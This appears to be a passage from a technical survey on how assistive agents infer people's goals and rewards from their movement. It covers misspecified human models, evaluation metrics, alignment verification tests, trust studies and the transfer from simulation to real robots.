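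Of the things lost without a hand-built model, *calibration* probably matters most to an assistant. Probabilities are calibrated if goals given a probability of 0.7 turn out to be right about 70% of the time. As the mud example showed, an agent needs reliable probabilities to decide whether a question is worth asking. GRAIL's scores only rank the goals. A network trained to name the correct goal can give probabilities, but Anschel and Keren (2026) argue in *WoRD* that this training encourages overconfidence. Each training example has one correct label, even if the visible part of the path fits two goals equally well.

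An alternative to training a network to name goals directly is to train it on how people move towards a given destination, then use Bayes' rule to infer the destination. On recordings of pedestrians and vehicles, this method kept several goals plausible while the path was ambiguous, whereas classifiers became overconfident. This suggests that the overconfidence comes from training a network to name goals directly, and that a learned model of movement can avoid it. The list of destinations can also change without retraining.

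MindZero's entropy term serves a similar purpose. In the household simulation, removing it cut the speed-up from 19.1% to 5.2%. But the grid version can propose only two of the 28 pairs at a time, so it implicitly gives the other 26 a probability of zero, even before the principal has moved far enough to rule them out.

A trained network also depends on the behaviour it learned from. If the park closes, GRAIL will still predict that the person will walk north to the store, and it will treat a step east as evidence that they are going to work. An inverse planner can calculate new routes as soon as someone updates the map. MindZero trained on randomly generated grids, so it can handle new layouts of the same kind, but it learned which movements are sensible from the planner that scored its guesses.

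Finally, a network's inferences are harder to explain than those of inverse planning, which lets a designer check how probable each step was under each goal. LAIP produces a similar record. With MindZero, a designer can read the proposed goals but not the calculation behind them. Doering and colleagues' network lets a designer edit an inferred desire and see how the predictions change. When the researchers replaced the inferred desire with one for a different activity, the probability of that activity's destinations rose by 0.34 on average. Marking the true destination as closed in the principal's inferred beliefs lowered its probability by only about 0.015.

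They also made the same kinds of changes to the simulated principals and checked where those principals would go. The edited network's first guess matched the principals' behavior in only 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the test. A designer can therefore adjust a part of the network named "belief" or "desire", but the network may not respond as the principal would.

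## What if people do not behave as the model assumes?

Any agent that infers a goal from movement relies on a principal model, and the model is *misspecified* if its assumptions are false of the person it describes. On an ordinary walk across a map, the model can be wrong in four ways. A commuter takes the longer of two routes out of habit. A visitor walks around a building instead of through it because they don't know it is unlocked. Someone heads for a café when the agent has considered only the bank and the station. Someone else sets off for the bank and decides halfway to go to the station. In each case the agent still gets an answer from Bayes' rule, often a confident one.

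### Habits that look like evidence

The Boltzmann rule treats every choice as an independent decision. In the mud example, twenty detours in a row favoured a penalty of *w* = 20 over *w* = 2 by 13 to 1. But if the principal chose the detour on the first day and then repeated it without thinking, the twenty trips reflect only one decision. The agent has then counted the same evidence twenty times, and the odds should be about 1.1 to 1.

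*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) proposes a model that allows for habits. It assumes that a person chooses a whole policy, with probability proportional to exp(β × the policy's expected reward), and then sticks to it. Its prior favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. If a commuter with a known destination takes the longer route four days running, this model predicts the longer route on the fifth day, whereas the Boltzmann rule still predicts the shorter one.

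The researchers tested both models on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players make and deliver soup. The models predicted each player's next action in three kitchens. The Boltzmann rule did no better than random guessing in any of them. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate recordings of other people in the same kitchens, although it learned about each player from only one game of less than three minutes. Agents trained with it also cooperated better with a simulated person than agents trained with the Boltzmann rule. But giving those agents a memory of their partner's actions made little difference, so the improvement may not have come from adapting to individual habits.

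The objective was known throughout, so the study tested how well behaviour could be predicted and did not test inference. Inference depends on how a model's predictions differ between candidate objectives, and a model can predict badly in the same way under all of them. Laidlaw and Dragan are therefore probably going too far when they argue that a model must explain behaviour under a known reward before anyone can use it to infer the correct one. For example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' strengthened Boltzmann method usually picked the right gem late in the trajectory, even when the principal had planned badly.

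### Biases that reveal more than good planning

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an agent can often learn more from a principal who makes mistakes than from one who never does, if the agent knows what kind of mistakes to expect. They simulated biased principals by changing one part of value iteration at a time. For instance, one principal overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and another planned only a few steps ahead.

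One test used a slippery five-by-five grid with a hole and two rewards. If the farther reward is worth 4, a perfect planner goes round the hole to reach it whether the nearer one is worth 0 or 1. A principal who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0. An observer can therefore tell which value the nearer reward has from the short-sighted principal's route, but not from the perfect planner's.

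In a simulated driving task with four candidate objectives, a driver with a long planning horizon behaved much the same under all of them, so the agent still gave the true objective a probability of about 25%. With a short horizon, that probability rose to about 50%. On small random problems, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses could make behaviour more informative than perfect planning. But that comparison used the most helpful strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference harder.

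All of this assumes that the agent models the bias correctly. Suppose the far goal is equally likely to be worth more or less than the near one, and the agent expects a principal to choose the better goal 88% of the time. If the principal is short-sighted and always chooses the near goal, then after three trips the agent is 99.75% sure that the near goal is better, even though it is wrong half the time.

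If it had ignored the trips, it would still have been right half the time, but it would have given each objective a probability of one half. Chan and colleagues scored agents by minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true objective, so lower is better. The average score is 3.0 for the agent that learned from the trips and 0.69 for the one that ignored them. In their experiments too, wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule could be worse than learning nothing. An agent that is falsely certain also has no reason to ask a question.

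The model didn't have to be exact. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming the Boltzmann rule, and so did mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another. But the principals were all simulated and each had a single bias, whereas real people have several at once.

### How much does a small error matter?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model of how people behave can lead to a very wrong inferred objective.

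Their example is essentially a principal who can stop anywhere along a road, with a single number representing which end they prefer. Suppose someone who strongly prefers the west end also wildly overrates one tiny stretch at the east end. The stretch is so short that it hardly affects where they usually stop, so a model that leaves out this quirk is almost perfect. But if the agent sees them stop there, it concludes that they prefer the east. When actions are continuous, a quirk like this exists for any set of observations and any assumed model, and it can push the squared error above half its maximum possible value. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the actions the agent sees. The proof also doesn't cover a grid with only five possible moves.

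Under further assumptions, they prove a reassuring limit:

expected squared error in the objective ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*

Here *D* measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the principal's real ones, averaged over the states the principal visits. Halving *D* halves the limit. The constant *c* comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that if an action becomes less attractive as a weight increases, it doesn't become attractive again as the weight increases further. This assumption can fail on very simple maps. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid where going up from the centre is best if the unknown value is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. They also assume that only one objective fits the data best.

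The limit may be too loose to be useful. The larger test grids have five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the principal discounts by 0.97 instead, the formula allows *D* to be as high as 500, although the candidate values for the goal range only from 1 to 4.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. On three grids with lava and a tempting smaller reward, the error in the inferred value stayed small when the simulated principal was only slightly short-sighted or slightly overconfident about not slipping. The researchers also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, who often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. An agent inferred the pad's position from a network trained to imitate them. The agent's estimate steadily improved as its model got closer to that network's behaviour.

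Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their conditions permit some errors, such as a wrong β, which only rescales the inferred rewards. But even a tiny error in the discount factor or the rules of movement can leave the inferred reward function at least 0.5 from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Potential shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and gives one cell a potential of 1,000. Entering the cell then earns an extra 980. Leaving it on the next step loses 1,000, which the discount reduces to 980. The two cancel, so the function fits the principal's behaviour perfectly. If the principal's real discount factor is 0.99, the loss counts as 990, and the same function makes passing through the cell 10 points worse. A potential of 100,000 would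 make it 1,000 points worse.

Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for a cell are numerically close, but they lead to opposite behaviour if nothing else matters. Skalse and Abate use a measure related to the worst-case regret that an inferred reward function could cause.

The results are compatible because they cover different situations. Hong and colleagues' experiments had one unknown number and their limit applies to the average error, while Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all possible reward functions. If the candidate objectives are a few destinations, none of them contains a potential of 1,000, so this failure can't occur. It can occur if the agent learns a separate reward for every possible move.

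### A principal who sees a different map

Sometimes the principal plans well but misunderstands the environment. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied grids with three-by-three blocks. Some blocks have a notch, a lighter cell that people can walk through. A principal who hasn't noticed this treats the whole block as a wall. The researchers call such a simplified picture of the task a *construal*.

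In the hardest case, the principal prefers a pink goal to a yellow one but doesn't know about the notches. On one grid, the principal can reach the pink goal without using a notch, and does. On the other two, only a notch leads to the pink goal, so the principal settles for yellow. An agent that assumes everyone understands notches sees two choices of yellow and one of pink, and wrongly infers that the principal prefers yellow.

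The remedy is to infer the objective and the construal together:

belief in an objective and a construal ∝ prior × probability of the movement given both

Suppose that a principal goes to the better of the goals they think they can reach 90% of the time, and that all four combinations are equally likely at first. The three trips then have these probabilities:

| | Understands notches | Doesn't understand notches |
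|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 |
| Prefers yellow | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 |

An agent that considers only the left column assigns yellow a probability of 0.90. An agent that considers both columns assigns pink a probability of 0.82, and 0.90 to the possibility that the principal doesn't understand notches. Rane and colleagues found the same reversal with full planning models.

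They then showed the routes of four simulated walkers to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether they had realised they could use the notches. In the hardest case, 70% of people identified the right preference, compared with at least 98% in the other three. The average answers about preference correlated at 0.97 with the joint model and 0.76 with the model that inferred only rewards, though these correlations rest on four cases. The instructions had told people that walkers might overlook the notches, so the study shows that people can reason about a construal when someone suggests it, but doesn't show whether they would think of it themselves.

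An agent has the same difficulty, because it needs a list of construals to consider. If a principal might notice or miss each of eight notches separately, there are 256 possible maps, and the agent has to plan on each one for every candidate objective.

### When every candidate is wrong

If the principal's goal isn't on the agent's list, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the goals that are. In the earlier open grid example, goal A is at (4,0) and goal B is at (4,4). Suppose the principal walks west from (0,0) to a café at (−4,0). With β = 1, each step west has a probability of 0.096 under A and 0.060 under B. West is a mistake in both cases, but it is more likely under A because a principal heading for B has two good moves instead of one. After four steps west, the agent gives A a probability of 0.87. It would give A the same probability after four steps east, which would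 take the principal to A.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes the underlying problem, which is that tracking uncertainty doesn't help when the agent assumes that one of its candidate objectives is correct. The paper proposes that the agent measure how well its candidates explain what the person does, and learn less when they explain it badly. The researchers demonstrated the method on a robot arm that learned from demonstrations and from people pushing it onto a different course.

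On the grid, the agent can do something similar by treating β as unknown. The four steps west have a probability of about 1 in 20,000 if β is 1 and the goals are equally likely. If β is 0, so the principal moves at random, the probability is 1 in 256. An agent that starts with equal belief in both values of β becomes 99% sure that β is 0, and its belief in A is only 0.50. After four steps east, the same agent gives A a probability of 0.86, so treating β as unknown weakens the inference very little when the list of goals is right.

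The agent cannot tell from low confidence alone what is wrong, because a missing goal, an unnoticed notch and a clumsy principal can all make β look low. The method also does not catch a missing goal that lies beyond a listed one. If the café is at (8,0), the first four steps look just like a trip to A, and the agent will be confident until the principal walks past A.

### Goals that change on the way

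Suppose the bank and the station are at opposite ends of a street, and the principal walks ten steps towards the bank before changing their mind. With β = 1, each step towards one of them multiplies the odds that it is the goal by 7.4. An agent that assumes a fixed goal must therefore observe ten steps back before the odds are even again, and an eleventh before it favours the station.

Baker and colleagues' model with changeable goals recovers much faster. With a 10% chance of a new goal after each step, it gives the station a probability of 0.31 after one step back and 0.78 after two. A higher chance of change would speed recovery further, but it would also make the agent discard useful evidence and overreact to single mistakes.

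Recognising that a principal's goal has changed doesn't settle which goal the assistant should serve. For example, a principal may set out determined to walk past the bakery, then go in when they reach it. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that when a person's preferences change or conflict between contexts, it becomes unclear what alignment with that person means. An assistance game avoids this question by assuming that the objective never changes.

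### Can behaviour separate biases from preferences?

A principal who turns back halfway might have made a mistake, come to believe the road is closed, or changed their mind. The agent could try to learn the principal's biases and objective together, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate them.

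If a principal walks straight to A, they may be a good planner who wants to reach A, someone who wants to avoid A but always chooses the worst available action, or someone who wants nothing and is just disposed to walk that way. All three explanations predict every step equally well, on this map and any other, so more observations can't distinguish them. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of each action depends only on β × value, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability the same.

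Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. It doesn't help here, because planning well to reach A and planning badly to avoid it differ by only two minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally simple. The explanation with no goal at all may be simpler than either.

The usual reply is that modest assumptions can rule out the absurd explanations. Requiring β to be positive, as the agents in these navigation studies do, excludes a principal who plans to fail. Tan and colleagues suggest a more general assumption, *resource rationality*, which holds that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Under this assumption, someone may stop planning before they realise that they need a second key, or follow a habit to avoid planning again, but they are unlikely to work out the best route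 and then do the opposite. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' limited-search planner uses this approach.

This reply depends on assumptions that have to come from outside the behaviour. It also handles absurd cases more easily than ordinary ones. A resource-rational person might take the dry detour every day because they hate mud or because they stopped thinking about the route years ago, and both explanations remain plausible. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

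### What if there is no reward function to find?

Tan and colleagues argue that people often use their reasons and values to work out what they prefer when they have to choose, instead of consulting a ranking they already have. People may also be unable to rank some options at all.

Suppose a principal can walk along the river or take a street past a friend's house, and can't say which is better. If the routes were equally good, making the river route one step shorter would make it the better one. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the principal would then choose the river 73% of the time instead of 50%. But someone torn between scenery and company might be just as torn as before. Giving each route a single number can't represent this, because one number is always higher unless the two are equal. *The Specification Trap* goes further and argues that some values have no common measure,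 so there are no correct weights for the agent to discover.

Goals that depend on the past are also hard to express as reward functions. A principal who has promised to return by the bridge cares which way they go, but a reward based on the current cell and action can't express that preference unless the state also records the promise.

Tan and colleagues still defend reward functions as approximations for narrow tasks in which people will trade one concern against another. A complete list of someone's preferences between routes would be enormous and would not help on a new map. A few weights for mud, distance and rugs fit in a small table and apply anywhere those features occur. Even *The Specification Trap* accepts that a fixed objective is often adequate for a limited task under outside supervision. It objects mainly to fixed objectives for autonomous systems whose actions change the world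 the objective was written for.

A model can also keep some of the convenience without assuming that every pair of options has a ranking. Tan and colleagues suggest, among other things, giving each option a separate score for each value. An agent that scored the two walks separately for scenery and company would find that neither scores higher on both, and could leave the choice to the principal.

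## What do the scores in these tests measure?

Researchers score agents on whether their beliefs about the intended objective are right, how soon they become right, and whether the principal is better off. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose a principal is walking to room A. Rooms A and B are behind an east gate, and room C is behind a west gate. The principal reaches the east gate after six steps and room A after six more, but needs three extra steps to unlock the gate if it is still shut. The agent starts between the gates, four steps from each, and can open a gate as soon as it arrives.

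One agent guesses B throughout, walks east and opens the gate in time. Another guesses C for three steps, then correctly switches to A. Those steps took it the wrong way, so it reaches the east gate after ten steps, just after the principal has unlocked it.

| | Always guesses B | Guesses C, then A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 0% | 80% |
| First correct guess | never | step 4 |
| Last incorrect guess | step 12 | step 3 |
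| Length of the principal's trip | 12 steps | 15 steps |

The agent that is always wrong about the objective still saves the principal three steps because A and B are in the same direction, whereas the usually correct agent identifies the objective too late to save any.

### Whether the belief is right

The most informative score for a belief is the probability it gives to the true goal. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) compares the inferred and true probabilities using *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When one goal is certainly true, the usual form of this divergence reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability given to that goal, which is the score Chan and colleagues used.

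*Top-1 accuracy* measures only whether the agent ranks the true goal first, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. The score can also depend on how ties are counted. Before the principal moves, an agent choosing between A and B may give each a probability of 0.5. Most earlier studies of goal recognition counted a tie for first place as correct, so this agent would score 100% before seeing anything. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) counts a tie as wrong, because an assistant with two equal candidates has to pick one at random. Under that rule the agent scores 0%, although a random pick would be right half the time.

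Accuracy can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. Doering and colleagues' network infers which of 24 places a principal believes are closed, and 76.1% of its answers are right. But no principal believes that more than five places are closed, so a program that always answered "open" would be right at least 79% of the time. The researchers therefore also report an *F1 score* for the closed places, which combines the share of closed places the network finds with the share of its "closed" answers that are right. The network scores 33.3%, and the program that always answers "open" scores zero.

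An agent can also be well calibrated without learning anything about a particular principal's objective. If principals choose A and B equally often, an agent that always gives each a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated.

### How soon the agent finds out

In their cooking studies, Ghose and colleagues record both when an agent first guesses correctly and when it last guesses incorrectly, because an early correct guess may be luck. An agent that named one of 30 meals at random at each of 19 steps would hit the right one at least once almost half the time. The last incorrect guess shows when the agent stopped being wrong, but one late mistake can change it a lot. An agent that was wrong only at the second-to-last step would get the same score as one that was wrong at every step up to then. The percentage of correct guesses would be higher for the first agent.

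When the principal changes goals, that percentage can hide how long the agent takes to recognise the new one. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) therefore also counts the steps between the change and the agent's next correct guess. In a demonstration with a physical robot, an older method identified the person's first recipe but had trouble recognising the new one until the final step. If the person had switched halfway through, that method could still have been right about half the time.

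Many studies report accuracy after the agent has observed a given share of the path, such as half. This makes trips of different lengths easier to compare, but the share can't be calculated until the trip ends. At the halfway point, the agent may also have enough time left to help on a long trip but not on a short one.

### Whether the principal benefits

Zhang and colleagues measure the benefit to the principal as a speed-up:

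speed-up = (time with the agent standing still / time with the agent helping) − 1

In the gates example, the agent that always guesses B gives a speed-up of 15/12 − 1 = 25%, and the other agent gives none.

How much a wrong guess matters depends on the task. An agent that acted on random goals had a speed-up of 0.0% on Zhang and colleagues' grid and −2.2% in their simulated household, so it was hardly worse than one that stood still. Ghose and colleagues point out that in the cooking game, an agent that did every step wrong could double the length of the task.

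Top-1 accuracy counts only the agent's most likely guess, but the second and third guesses can matter too. When Zhang and colleagues had their household agent propose only its most likely goal, the speed-up fell from 19.1% to 10.3%.

A benefit to the user doesn't show that the agent inferred the user's goal. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes one kind of helper that has no information about the user's goal and tries to increase their *empowerment*, roughly their influence over what happens next. If such a helper saves the user time, it does so without inferring their goal.

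Different measures of the same inference can be only weakly correlated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert and instructive demonstrations by measuring the agent's regret, the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the divergence between the routes that the two reward functions would produce. *Cronbach's alpha* for these measures, which would be 1 if they rose and fell together perfectly, was only 0.47. For three measures on a common scale, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.23.

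The muddy map shows why the agreement can be so weak. Suppose the muddy route costs 6 + 3*w*, the dry detour costs 16, and the true value of *w* is 2. An agent that infers *w* = 4 takes the detour and has a regret of 4. An agent that infers *w* = 20 makes a much larger error about the reward but takes the same detour, so its regret is also 4. If the detour cost only 10, it would be the best route for all three values of *w*, and neither agent would have any regret.

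Instructive demonstrations did better than expert ones on all three measures, so their ranking doesn't depend on which measure is used. If two methods had closer scores, their ranking could change with the measure.

### Earning reward without knowing the goal

*ColorGrid* (2025) shows how an agent can earn reward without inferring anything. Its map has 32 by 32 cells, and a tenth of them contain blocks in three colours. At any time one colour is the goal, and only the principal, a trained program, knows which. The principal and the agent share a reward when either collects a block of the goal colour, and a penalty when either collects another colour. Whenever one of them collects a block, a new one of the same colour appears elsewhere, so no colour runs out.

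The goal colour also has a 1 in 32 chance of being redrawn at each step. The new draw picks a different colour two times in three, so the goal switches with a probability of 2.08% per step. To help, an agent has to keep watching what the principal collects.

The researchers trained an agent with a version of PPO in which each player learns separately. They changed the reward for the goal colour, which changed what an agent could expect from picking up a block at random:

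| Goal colour | Other colours | Average for a random block | What the trained agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | +0.67 | Collected every colour |
| +2 | −1 | 0 | Often collected the goal colour, with some mistakes |
| +1 | −1 | −0.33 | Collected nothing |

When the goal colour was worth 4, the agent could ignore the principal and still earn an average of 2 for every three blocks. When it was worth 1, the agent did nothing, which avoided every penalty but didn't help the principal. When it was worth 2, collecting at random and collecting nothing both averaged zero, so the agent had to attend to the principal to do better. This was the only setting in which it often collected the right colour.

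It still did worse than a simple program, which beat every trained agent in the comparison by heading for the nearest block of the colour the principal last collected.

A low reward doesn't show that the agent lacks information, either. In other runs, the researchers told both players the goal colour. With the full penalty from the start, both learned to avoid blocks instead of acting on this information, and their combined reward ended at −0.7 or −1.0. When the penalty rose gradually during training, the reward reached 32.8, or 48.8 if the players' networks were also trained to predict the goal colour.

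The comparison of the three reward settings used one random seed, so the table describes a single trained agent for each setting. Another run might have turned out differently, particularly at +2, where the agent's behaviour was mixed. It would also help to know what share of each agent's collected blocks had the goal colour. An agent that ignored the principal would get about one third right whatever the rewards were, so a higher share would be direct evidence of inference.

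### Certifying an agent with a few questions

Average scores describe how an agent did on the maps in a test. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) ask when a short test can guarantee that an agent will act well. They call an agent aligned on a map if its regret from every starting state is at most a tolerance ε. They then look for the smallest set of questions that separates aligned agents from misaligned ones.

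Checking an agent can be much easier than inferring its objective, because the tester already knows the right answer. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, the principal's true additional penalty for each muddy cell is 5, and the map has a six-step route through three muddy cells and a ten-step dry detour. The detour is the right route, and any agent whose own mud penalty is above 4/3 will prefer it. Apart from an exact tie at 4/3, the tester can therefore check the agent on this map by asking which route it prefers, without learning whether its penalty is 2 or 20.

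Brown and colleagues prove that exact tests exist if the agent acts optimally for some reward function that is a weighted sum of the same features as the principal's. The tester can ask for the weights, for the rewards or values of particular states, or for preferences between routes. On a grid adapted from Leike and colleagues' collection, the reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water. Two comparisons are enough to certify any agent that meets the conditions. The agent has to prefer reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary cells, and crossing ordinary cells to crossing water.

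Watching an agent's moves gives a weaker guarantee. If the tester assumes nothing about how the agent chooses, no finite number of observed moves can certify the agent exactly, because an agent moving at random might get them all right. In a test of five cells, each with one correct move out of four, a random agent would pass 1 time in 1,024. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which cells to test. The most accurate used cells along especially informative routes. A shorter test, built from separate cells, passed more misaligned agents.

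When a principal can't write down a reward function, the test has to come from their preferences. In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues built tests from comparisons made by a simulated principal. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 comparisons the principal had made. A pilot test based on real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

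### Two maps that cover all the others

A certificate for one map may not hold on another. If the dry detour takes sixteen steps, a principal with a mud penalty of 5 prefers it, because the muddy route totals 21 in steps and penalties. An agent with a penalty of 2 would pass the earlier test but walk through the mud on this map.

Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built maps can be enough to check an agent for every map with the same cells and true rewards. They reuse Amin and Singh's choice between staying in a cell and taking a lottery over the best and worst cells. A tester who already knows a cell's value can check it once from each side instead of searching for it.

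Suppose a cell should be worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tester allows an error of 0.05. One map offers a 55% chance of the best cell, which the agent should turn down. Another offers a 65% chance, which it should accept. An agent that makes both choices must value the cell at between 0.55 and 0.65. Each map can test all its cells at once, so the number of maps doesn't grow with the number of cells.

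The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally for one fixed reward function, which a trained network may not do. The reward must depend only on the cell. The tester must know the principal's rewards, fully control the rules of movement, and see what the agent would do in every cell, which means checking 98 choices on each ten-by-ten map.

The error allowed for each cell can also be very small. To guarantee a total loss below ε, the scaled rewards have to match to within ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an agent can collect at most 100 in total on this scale. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 1 requires every cell's value to be right to within 0.005, so the two lotteries in the example would have to offer 59.5% and 60.5%. An agent that failed this stricter test might still be good enough, since an error slightly above the limit in one cell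 need not cause a loss of 1.

### Trust when no objective is correct

These tests need a known objective to compare the agent with. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023), people instead decided for themselves how to balance two conflicting aims. In a simulated mission, students guided a soldier through 40 sites that might contain gunmen. At each site, an agent recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Waiting for the robot took about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it took away 5 points of health.

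The agent had to infer one weight, the importance of health compared with time. In its principal model, a student follows a recommendation with probability equal to their current trust in the agent, and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann rule. This matters because a student who follows advice out of trust reveals little about their own priorities.

Each student did three missions, each with a different agent. One agent had fixed weights and assumed that the student shared them. Another inferred the student's weights to predict what the student would do, but still based its recommendations on its own. The adaptive agent based its recommendations on the inferred weights. For 24 students, the learning agents began with a uniform belief about the weight, and the average results were:

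| | Fixed weights | Infers but keeps its own weights | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Team performance combines the percentages of health and time left at the end, weighted by the priorities each student stated before the mission. Students trusted the adaptive agent significantly more than the other two, but team performance did not differ significantly. Bhat and colleagues conclude that adapting builds trust while maintaining performance. With so few students and such varied results, the study can't rule out a moderate improvement in performance. The number of recommendations followed is also hard to interpret, because an agent that has learned someone's priorities will more often recommend what they would have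 done anyway.

Another 30 students worked with agents that started from a belief based on earlier participants. All three agents received about the same trust scores, between 0.71 and 0.73, and performance again did not differ significantly. Students were less willing to rely on the adaptive agent than on the one with fixed weights, perhaps because its changes made it less predictable. Even the agent that never learned had a higher average trust score here than the adaptive agent had in the other group. The comparison is loose because the students were different, but it suggests that a good starting assumption can lead to as much trust as successful inference.

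Matching the weights was enough for alignment here because the student and the agent chose between the same two actions. An earlier study with a similar design, *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), notes that matching weights isn't enough when the two do separate jobs, and suggests using a test like Brown and colleagues' then.

### What a sound test needs

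A test of goal inference needs maps on which the candidate goals require different behaviour. Moving room B behind the west gate would show that the agent that always guesses B is wrong, just as moving the cheese shows which maze agents have learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. Researchers should report results on such maps separately, because good results on ordinary maps can hide poor ones in an overall average.

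The scores should also be compared with those of a method that ignores what the principal is doing now. In Doering and colleagues' test, guessing the place that a new principal had visited most often was right 15.4% of the time. The network did no better after seeing a tenth of the path, but did better after seeing a fifth. Another check is to hide the principal's movements from the agent, since its score should fall if it was using them.

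Testing on new principals shows whether the agent has learned to infer goals or just the habits of the people it trained on, but the new group may be easier or harder to predict. Halfway along the path, Doering and colleagues' network was right 36% of the time for both familiar and new principals. Inverse planning was right 35% of the time for familiar principals and 40% for new ones, which suggests that the new principals were more predictable and that the network did not benefit from this. The test locations need to be new as well. Zhang and colleagues tested their household agent in two simulated apartments, one of which is also on their list of training apartments.

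Finally, the penalty for wrong help has to be large enough that blind guessing doesn't raise the average score. If there are *n* equally likely goals and the right help gains *g*, a blind guess breaks even when the penalty is *g*/(*n* − 1). *ColorGrid*'s middle setting meets this condition, with three colours, a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1. *ColorGrid* suggests that real life is closer to the setting where guessing loses points on average, because many actions do harm and only a few help. A high penalty during training can teach an agent to do nothing, but researchers can introduce it gradually and apply it in full during the test. An agent that does nothing then scores zero, and one that guesses blindly scores less than zero on average.

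## Which simplifications limit transfer to real robots?

Typical tests of goal inference make simplifying assumptions that a robot in a home or an office can't count on. The agent knows the map and everyone's exact position. The principal and the agent take turns choosing from a few possible moves. The principal is usually a program, and it has one goal from a short list, which never changes. A wrong move by the agent wastes a step or two.

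Not all of these seven simplifications will necessarily make a robot fail. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the *reality gap*, how far a simulation differs from the real world, from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well the same agent does in the two. An agent that tolerates the differences can perform well despite a large reality gap, so simulators don't have to be perfect copies. To show that a simplification matters, researchers need evidence that removing it changes the results.

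Some of the differences are physical and involve sensing, motion and delay. Others arise because people don't behave like simulated principals.

### Known maps and exact positions

On a grid, the agent reads the principal's position directly. A robot has to estimate it from cameras or laser scans, and can mistake an estimation error for a deliberate move. In the earlier example with goals A and B, the probability of A is 0.87 after four steps east. If the robot misreads the last of those steps as a step north, the probability falls to 0.48.

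Errors that nobody has anticipated are more dangerous than known sensor errors, because an agent that knows how often its sensor is wrong can allow for this. Suppose the sensor reports the wrong direction one time in five, and each wrong direction is equally likely. A first step that looks like north then lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.26, instead of to 0.18 with a perfect sensor. The evidence is weaker, but the method still works.

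Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, found several of these simplifications when they moved a search program from simulation to Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. Spot had to find objects such as a fridge or a backpack on a floor of a university building, mapping the space as it went. The researchers told the robot what to look for, so the study measures the gap between simulation and a physical robot without any goal inference.

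Spot found the right object in 30 of 66 trials, or 45.5%, compared with 53.9% in the earlier simulation. The other 36 trials ended like this:

| Why the search failed | Trials |
|---|---|
| The robot stopped at the wrong object | 15 |
| Time ran out | 14 |
| The robot entered an area outside the experiment | 5 |
| An operator stopped the robot before it reached a glass wall | 2 |

The depth camera had not registered the glass, so the map showed open space and the planner routed the robot through it. Spot's collision detection did not trigger either. The camera was reliable only up to about three metres, while the simulated one reached five. Motion blur made the program miss objects as large as rubbish bins until the researchers lowered its confidence threshold for reporting objects. That change may have contributed to the 15 stops at wrong objects, since a lower threshold also produces more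 false detections.

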